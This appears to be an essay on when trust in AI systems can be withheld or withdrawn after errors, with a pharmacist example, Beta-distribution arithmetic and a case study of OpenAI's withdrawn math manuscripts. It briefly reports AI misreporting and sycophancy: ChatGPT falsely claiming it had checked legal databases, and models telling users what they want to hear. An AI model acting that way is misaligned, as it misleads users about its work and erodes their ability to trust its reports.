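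Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that repetition has a limit. A "stubborn" model could give the same wrong answer in every test and earn Strong Warrant each time. If the pharmacist's system had learned from an outdated table that the two drugs are safe together, it might well say so however the question was worded and whichever patient it concerned. So a reversal gives the pharmacist a good reason not to act on the answer, but consistency is a much weaker reason to act on it.

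### What would a trustworthy system need?

Counting errors and repeating questions may not be enough to establish how reliable a system is. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, by Nahema Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research, sets out three requirements for a system whose reliability would be easier to establish.

The system must be demonstrably competent. Marchal and colleagues want developers to meet agreed thresholds in each field, in tests supervised by experts, before they release a system widely. The system should distinguish established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, which current models often mix together. It should also keep its knowledge current. For example, when it learns that a regulator has withdrawn a drug, it should revise the other advice that depended on that drug. And it should judge whether the other AI agents that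 supply it with information are reliable.

The system must also state its claims so that others could show them to be wrong, which Marchal and colleagues call falsifiability. On request, it should explain what evidence it used, how it weighed conflicting studies, and under what conditions its conclusion would no longer hold. "Safe together, unless the patient's kidneys are failing" is more useful than "safe together" because it is easier to refute. The explanation must match how the system reached its conclusion. This is hard to guarantee, and AISI's results on silent reasoning suggest that it may be getting harder.

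Finally, the system should reliably behave as an intellectually virtuous person would, avoiding false statements, admitting the limits of its knowledge and revising its views in response to evidence. Marchal and colleagues think only the system's behaviour matters here, whatever its internal states.

They add that trustworthiness also depends on institutions. Peer review and penalties for dishonesty support our confidence in human experts, and AI systems would need their own institutions. Some of these would help with the problems of testing. For example, a secure digital credential could identify which version of a model is answering, so that the pharmacist could tell whether somebody had tested that version. Public logs could record major updates and retractions. For fields such as medicine, Marchal and colleagues want the public to have a say in what error rate is unacceptable, which no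 statistical rule can determine.

This openness has drawbacks. Long explanations take time to read, and people sometimes rely on a system more merely because it explains its answer. A busy pharmacist might find a page of reasoning more convincing than a bare "yes" without checking any of it.

These are requirements for deserving trust, not for being a possible object of it.

### Checking the answer instead of the source

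Sometimes the reliability of a source does not matter. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

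People can accept this proof without trusting the system that wrote it. They have to trust the checking program and confirm that the statement it checked is the conjecture, but they can examine both without knowing anything about the system. The theorem would be just as secure if the system had produced a thousand failed proofs beforehand or often guessed at historical dates. But the proof is little evidence that the next claim the system makes without one will be true.

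People can verify an output in this way when a claim comes with something that is much easier to check than to find. If a system gives two numbers as the prime factors of a larger one, anyone with a computer can multiply them and check that both are prime. If it attributes a sentence to an article, the reader can look for it there. A source that is usually wrong can still be very useful for such claims, since a wrong answer wastes only the effort of checking it.

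The claim that two drugs are safe together, by contrast, depends on trials, case reports and knowledge of how the body breaks down each drug, and cannot be calculated from agreed premises. It means that the combination does no harm in many kinds of patients, most of whom nobody has studied. The opposite claim would be easier to support. If the system had described the combination as dangerous and cited a well-documented case, the pharmacist could have read the report in a few minutes, but no single document could show that the combination is safe.

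The pharmacist should look the combination up in an interaction database. Doing so means relying on the people who compile the database, who have a longer record than the system and use public methods, so it does not verify the answer the way Lean verifies a proof. If the system listed the studies behind its answer, the pharmacist could confirm that they exist and report no harm. But the pharmacist would also need to know how thoroughly the system usually searches to judge whether it had missed a study that did report harm.

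## What does withdrawing trust require when reliability is unknown?

The pharmacist may be able to learn from an interaction database whether these two drugs are safe together, but still has to decide how to treat the system's next answer. They can withdraw some or all of their trust if they trusted the system before; otherwise, they can only go on withholding it.

The pharmacist may check the system's next answer whether they withdraw trust or withhold it, but for different reasons. Withdrawing trust requires something that counts against the system, such as a baseless answer, while withholding it requires only that the pharmacist has no good reason to trust the system. Only withdrawing trust can be a response to a broken norm, so it matters whether people trust a new system to begin with.

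### Does a new source start with any trust?

The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them, and that this belief is reasonable unless there is cause for doubt. His contemporary David Hume thought that we believe witnesses because experience has taught us that what they say usually matches the facts. The modern dispute about believing strangers goes back to these two views. Hume's successors, known as reductionists, hold that any reason to believe what someone says must ultimately come from perception, memory and inference.

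C. A. J. Coady defended Reid's side by arguing that we can check very little of what we learn from others. Most people have never verified their own date of birth. Elizabeth Fricker replied that believing people by default makes us gullible, and that hearers should watch each speaker for signs of dishonesty or incompetence. Both sides can accept most everyday cases. When a student says they are from Vermont, Magnus believes it immediately. A reductionist can say this is because Magnus has plenty of evidence that students know where they are from and rarely lie about it.

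If default trust extends to AI systems, the pharmacist's system started with some trust that could be withdrawn. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, asks whether the reductionism debate also arises for AI. Most accounts of testimony require an intention to communicate, and Bell presumes that current systems have no mental states, so on those accounts their answers are not testimony. Some philosophers respond by revising the concept of testimony. Bell instead proposes modeling an AI system as if it were a human testifier, much as scientists use one thing to model another, while keeping track of how the two differ.

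To apply this method to default trust, we ask what makes the default reasonable for people and whether AI systems share it. Reid's reason was that people speak the truth unless something tempts them not to. Developers reward right answers in training, which may give a system a similar tendency. But tests that give no credit for "I don't know" encourage guessing, and language models tend to tell users what they want to hear. These differences make the default easier to defeat, though they do not cancel it. Anyone who knows how often current models guess has some reason to doubt a new one before asking it anything.

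Magnus starts from no trust and, adapting a rule from the sociologist Harry Collins, advises us not to trust chatbots unless we have a reason that we can explain clearly. A reductionist can still give a new system some trust, because the record of its previous version, or of similar systems, can be some evidence about it, although updates sometimes make a system worse. The two views therefore often support the same modest amount of trust, which an error can reduce, and they differ most over a system unlike any before it.

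The pharmacist may also have trusted the system without good reason. If they now stop, they may be responding to the baseless answer or correcting their own mistake. If they would have stopped anyway after reading an article about how often chatbots guess, their loss of trust would be weak evidence about what the system did on this occasion, and they would not be holding the system to account.

### Benjamin Lange on deferring to AI

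In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Benjamin Lange asks when it is rational to give an AI system's judgement special weight. Lange calls a system an epistemic authority if it is in a much better position than the user to get at the truth in some domain. So a system might be an authority on drug interactions for a patient but not for an experienced pharmacist.

One view is that users should replace their own reasons with an authority's verdict. Suppose a system is right about 95% of drug combinations and a pharmacist about 85%. A pharmacist who overrules the system whenever the two disagree will be right less often than one who always defers. The pharmacist can do better than the system only if they can tell which cases it gets wrong.

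Lange thinks they sometimes can, and that replacing one's own reasons is especially risky with AI. A human expert's hesitation or incoherence can alert others to a mistake, but AI systems often lack such warning signs. A doctor who drops their own reasoning in favour of an unexplained diagnosis has nothing to check it against. So Lange proposes a "total evidence" view, on which users give an authority's output great weight but combine it with what they know themselves.

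On this view, even a user with a recognised authority should withhold or revisit deference in four situations:

- The question falls outside the domain in which someone validated the system, as when a system tested on adults gets a question about a newborn.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable source disagrees.
- The user knows something that the system probably did not consider, such as a herbal remedy that the patient takes.

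Of these, only evidence of bias or recurring errors clearly counts against the source. If the pharmacist overrules the system because they know about the herbal remedy, they need not trust it less afterward. A single baseless answer is not yet a recurring error.

The pharmacist's system is not an authority in the first place, because nobody has demonstrated its reliability. Lange therefore advises withholding deference from it and from most other systems. Lange expects few current systems to qualify as authorities, although some medical-imaging systems come close after rigorous clinical validation in a narrow field.

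But someone who withholds deference can still give an answer some weight. Suppose the pharmacist thinks two drugs are as likely to interact as not, and a source gets two-thirds of such questions right, whichever the true answer is. The source's answer should raise the pharmacist's confidence in that answer from 50% to 67%. This is far from deference, but it means that someone who follows Lange's advice can still have a little trust to withdraw.

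### An illustration of how much one error should matter

In this invented example, a pharmacist consults two sources, the Newcomer and the Veteran, and expects each to be right 80% of the time. The pharmacist has very little experience with the Newcomer and a great deal with the Veteran.

A Beta distribution can represent both states of mind. It spreads belief over every level of reliability between 0 and 1. Under Beta(*a*, *b*), the expected reliability is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each right answer adds 1 to *a* and each wrong answer adds 1 to *b*. Someone who starts with Beta(1, 1), which treats all levels as equally likely, reaches Beta(4, 1) after three right answers and no wrong ones, and Beta(400, 100) after 399 right answers and 99 wrong ones.

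| | Newcomer | Veteran |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the error | Beta(4, 1) | Beta(400, 100) |
| Expected reliability | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Range that holds the middle 95% of belief | 0.40 to 0.99 | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Expected reliability after one error | 4/6 = 0.667 | 400/501 = 0.798 |

One error lowers the Newcomer's expected reliability by about 13 percentage points and the Veteran's by about 0.2. In general, if the expected reliability is *m*, one error lowers it by *m*/(*a* + *b* + 1), so the drop is larger when there is less evidence. We therefore have a reason to react more strongly to a source's mistakes when we do not know how reliable it is.

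The drop also matters in practice. Suppose 5% of the combinations the pharmacist asks about are dangerous, and each source is equally reliable on safe and dangerous ones. Before the error, a combination that either source calls safe has a 1.3% chance of being dangerous. After the error, that chance rises to 2.6% for the Newcomer and stays at 1.3% for the Veteran.

Both recover equally quickly. Four right answers in a row bring each back to 0.80 (8/10 for the Newcomer and 404/505 for the Veteran).

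The model assumes that every question is equally hard and that, once we know how reliable the source is, one mistake does not make another more likely. It also counts false answers, whereas the problem with the pharmacist's system was that it had no basis for its answer. But the arithmetic is the same if the distribution represents the share of answers that have some support.

### Could someone be too ignorant to withdraw trust?

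A defender of the five-step argument might object that Beta(4, 1) assumes too much, because it rests on treating all levels of reliability as equally likely before the first question. Someone who knows nothing about a system might refuse to choose a starting distribution and instead allow every Beta distribution as a possibility.

After *s* right answers and *f* wrong ones, a person who started from Beta(*a*, *b*) expects a reliability of

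(*a* + *s*)/(*a* + *b* + *s* + *f*).

A large enough *a* brings the expected reliability arbitrarily close to 1, and a large enough *b* brings it arbitrarily close to 0. Even after 1,000 right answers and no mistakes, someone who started from Beta(1, 1,000,000) still expects a reliability of only about 0.001. So for a person who allows every starting point, the expected reliability may lie anywhere between 0 and 1 after any finite record. An error doesn't change that range, so it gives the person no estimate to lower. Philosophers call this problem belief inertia.

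However, from each admissible starting point, the system's expected reliability is lower after the error. The person can therefore say that, whatever reliability they should have expected before, they should expect less now. This might count as trusting the system less in a minimal sense, but it gives them no guidance about how much weight the next answer deserves.

Belief inertia does little to help a defender who says we cannot trust a system until someone verifies its reliability. It stops us from gaining trust as completely as it stops us from losing it, so no test could ever verify the system to the defender's satisfaction. If testing can end our ignorance, then our ignorance is like the pharmacist's ignorance of the Newcomer, and we can still withdraw trust.

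One can also be very cautious and still respond to evidence. Suppose someone allows only starting points where *a* + *b* = 2, so that their initial opinion carries as much weight as two answers. After three right answers, they expect a reliability somewhere between 0.6 and 1. If the next answer is wrong, both ends of the range fall, to 0.5 and 0.83. To be able to withdraw trust, this person only had to accept that a limited record could outweigh their initial opinion.

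### What users and developers have to do

Before anyone can react to an error, somebody has to find it and work out what it is evidence of. Neither users nor developers can do all of this alone.

| Requirement | What users can do | What developers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the error | Check some answers at random, as well as those that look odd | Show what each answer is based on |
| Tie it to this system and version | Save the question, the answer and the date | Label answers with the version and announce changes |
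| Judge whether it predicts more errors | Ask again in different words | Look for the cause and test similar questions |
| Fix the domain | Decide which tasks need checks | State where the system has passed tests and where it fails |
| Have another source | Keep a database and the skill to use it | Tell users when to consult one |
| Tell others | Report the error to colleagues and the developer | Collect reports and publish confirmed errors |
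| Restore trust | Try new questions of the same kind | Publish the correction and new test results |

Users count errors they don't notice as right answers. If a system is right 80% of the time and its users notice half of its mistakes, it will seem to them to be right 90% of the time. Users may also get worse at noticing mistakes. Lange warns that specialists who always defer to AI can lose the skill to challenge it, and sees it as an advantage of the total evidence view that it requires specialists to keep using their own judgement.

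Users depend on the developer to tell them which version they are using. Without that information, the pharmacist cannot tell whether an error in March is good evidence about the system in June, and may have to trust the whole product less, including versions that would never have made the mistake. A user who sees only the answer also cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model or elsewhere, for example in an outdated table the model used.

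Heil's view allows a loss of trust only if we expect further failings, so it matters especially whether one error predicts others. A flaw in an AI model can affect every hospital that uses the same version, so a report from one hospital can justify caution at all of them. By contrast, if a tired pharmacist misreads a label, we learn almost nothing about pharmacists at other hospitals.

People may react to mistakes more strongly than the evidence warrants. In experiments from 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let people choose whether to tie their pay to an algorithm's forecasts or a human's. People who had watched the algorithm perform and make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the human. Shehzaad Dhuliawala and colleagues ran a betting game in 2023 in which a few confident mistakes by an AI system damaged players' trust,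 which then recovered very slowly. In the Beta illustration, though, four right answers make up for one mistake. A slow recovery can still be sensible if a confident mistake shows that the system's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy.

It is also hard to decide how far the loss of trust should extend. Heil imagines a famous physicist who believes, because of motivated reasoning, that face masks give no protection against airborne illnesses. We should trust the physicist less about medicine, but perhaps no less about physics. With people, we have a fair idea of when unreliability in one subject suggests unreliability in another. With an AI system, withdrawing trust by subject may be a mistake. If the pharmacist's system answers without any basis whenever it finds no data, its mistakes will cluster around rare questions in every field, and it may remain excellent on common ones.

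An error can also cast doubt on answers the pharmacist has already accepted. Heil discusses how we may similarly come to trust a person's existing beliefs less, because people continually maintain their beliefs and may go wrong again in doing so. This explanation does not fit an answer saved in a hospital's records, which nobody maintains. A simpler explanation is that the error is also evidence about the process that produced the earlier answers, so the pharmacist should recheck any that concern similar cases.

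Withdrawing trust from a system is much easier when another source is available. Magnus recalls a 2023 case in which a court fined two lawyers for citing judicial opinions that ChatGPT had made up. When one of them asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, it replied that it had double-checked and found them in legal databases, which it could not consult. A pharmacist on a night shift with no database might have to keep relying on a system they no longer trust, and could only be more careful about how they use its answers.

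Reports from different users can reveal a pattern that none of them would see alone. If a hundred hospitals each receive one wrong answer about the same drug, each may dismiss it as an isolated error. A developer with all the reports can find the common cause, correct it, and test the system on new questions of the same kind.

Sources can also earn trust by changing how they work. Magnus points out that people never fully answered the early worries about Wikipedia, but that Wikipedia changed its policies in ways that made it harder to introduce misinformation. An AI developer could do something similar by requiring its system to cite evidence for every claim about drug safety.

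### Which of OpenAI's manuscripts deserve less trust?

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the results fall into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two.

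The three withdrawals therefore came from one mistake, and someone updating a Beta distribution should not count them as three independent errors. 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Some revisions repaired proofs or corrected statements, while others clarified assumptions or replaced an outdated citation. The repaired proofs are some evidence that the model leaves gaps in its arguments, but the outdated citation is very little evidence about its mathematics.

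An estimate of the model's error rate should divide the known errors by the number of manuscripts that somebody had checked carefully. Dividing by all 722 would count unchecked manuscripts as correct and suggest that the model almost never goes wrong. If mathematicians had checked 20 manuscripts by the time the sign error came to light, one serious mistake would suggest an error rate of about 5%. If they had checked 200, it would suggest 0.5%.

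About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, the proof-checking language. All three withdrawn manuscripts were among the roughly 400 without it. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection of the results, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Readers who took the warning seriously had already withheld some trust from these manuscripts, so they had less to withdraw after the sign error than readers who had believed everything.

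For the manuscripts without code, how much trust to withdraw should probably depend more on the kind of argument than on the subject. One of the withdrawn manuscripts concerned Weil classes, a topic in algebraic geometry, but a sign error can occur in any long calculation. A manuscript whose main result depends on such a calculation deserves somewhat less trust than before. One with a short argument deserves only slightly less, and a specialist can check it in an afternoon instead of relying on trust.

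The sign error is no reason, however, to doubt a proof that Lean has checked, because Lean would reject a step that a wrong sign made invalid. But Lean code does not always contain a checked proof of the main result. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, explains what readers need to establish first.

They need to know that the code states the right theorem. The post gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. The code looks right, but the statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as properly written, though it would not accept a proof of it. But if a misstatement happened to be true, Lean could verify a proof of the wrong theorem.

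Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 (13%) for which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. Its code proves an impressive corollary from the paper but not the conjecture itself, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. Lean has not checked the main theorems of these papers, just as it has not checked theorems with no code.

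Somebody also has to run the code, which can take more computing power than most readers have. When Anthropic asked the blog's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic provided temporary access to a 96-core machine. As of 12 November, nobody had systematically run all the necessary checks on OpenAI's collection, though Xena reported no reason to expect failures. It makes sense to withhold complete trust from a manuscript until those checks are done, but the sign error gives no further reason to withdraw trust.

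Most of the other practical requirements fall to OpenAI, because outsiders cannot rerun an unreleased model to see how often it makes sign errors. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes ten published summaries of the model's reasoning, a procedure for revising papers, and a plan to add more Lean proofs. The company also attached an explanation to each withdrawn manuscript, which helps readers look for the same flaw elsewhere.

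The mistake might also count against OpenAI. When the company published an earlier set of results, a spokesperson told Scientific American that it took responsibility for their correctness (*OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, 2026). If it accepts the same responsibility for the 722 manuscripts, the sign error reflects poorly on its checking. But the error turned up where OpenAI had said problems might lie, so it gives readers no new reason to doubt what the company says about how far it has verified its results.

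Some mathematicians want to withdraw their cooperation, which is different from withdrawing trust. The day after the release, a group that aims to protect mathematics from AI urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI, in a statement that Terence Tao reposted. The group complained that mathematicians had not asked for this work and that publishing over 700 papers at once was a display of power, according to 金融界. That complaint would be just as strong if every manuscript were correct, so it gives no reason to believe any of them less.
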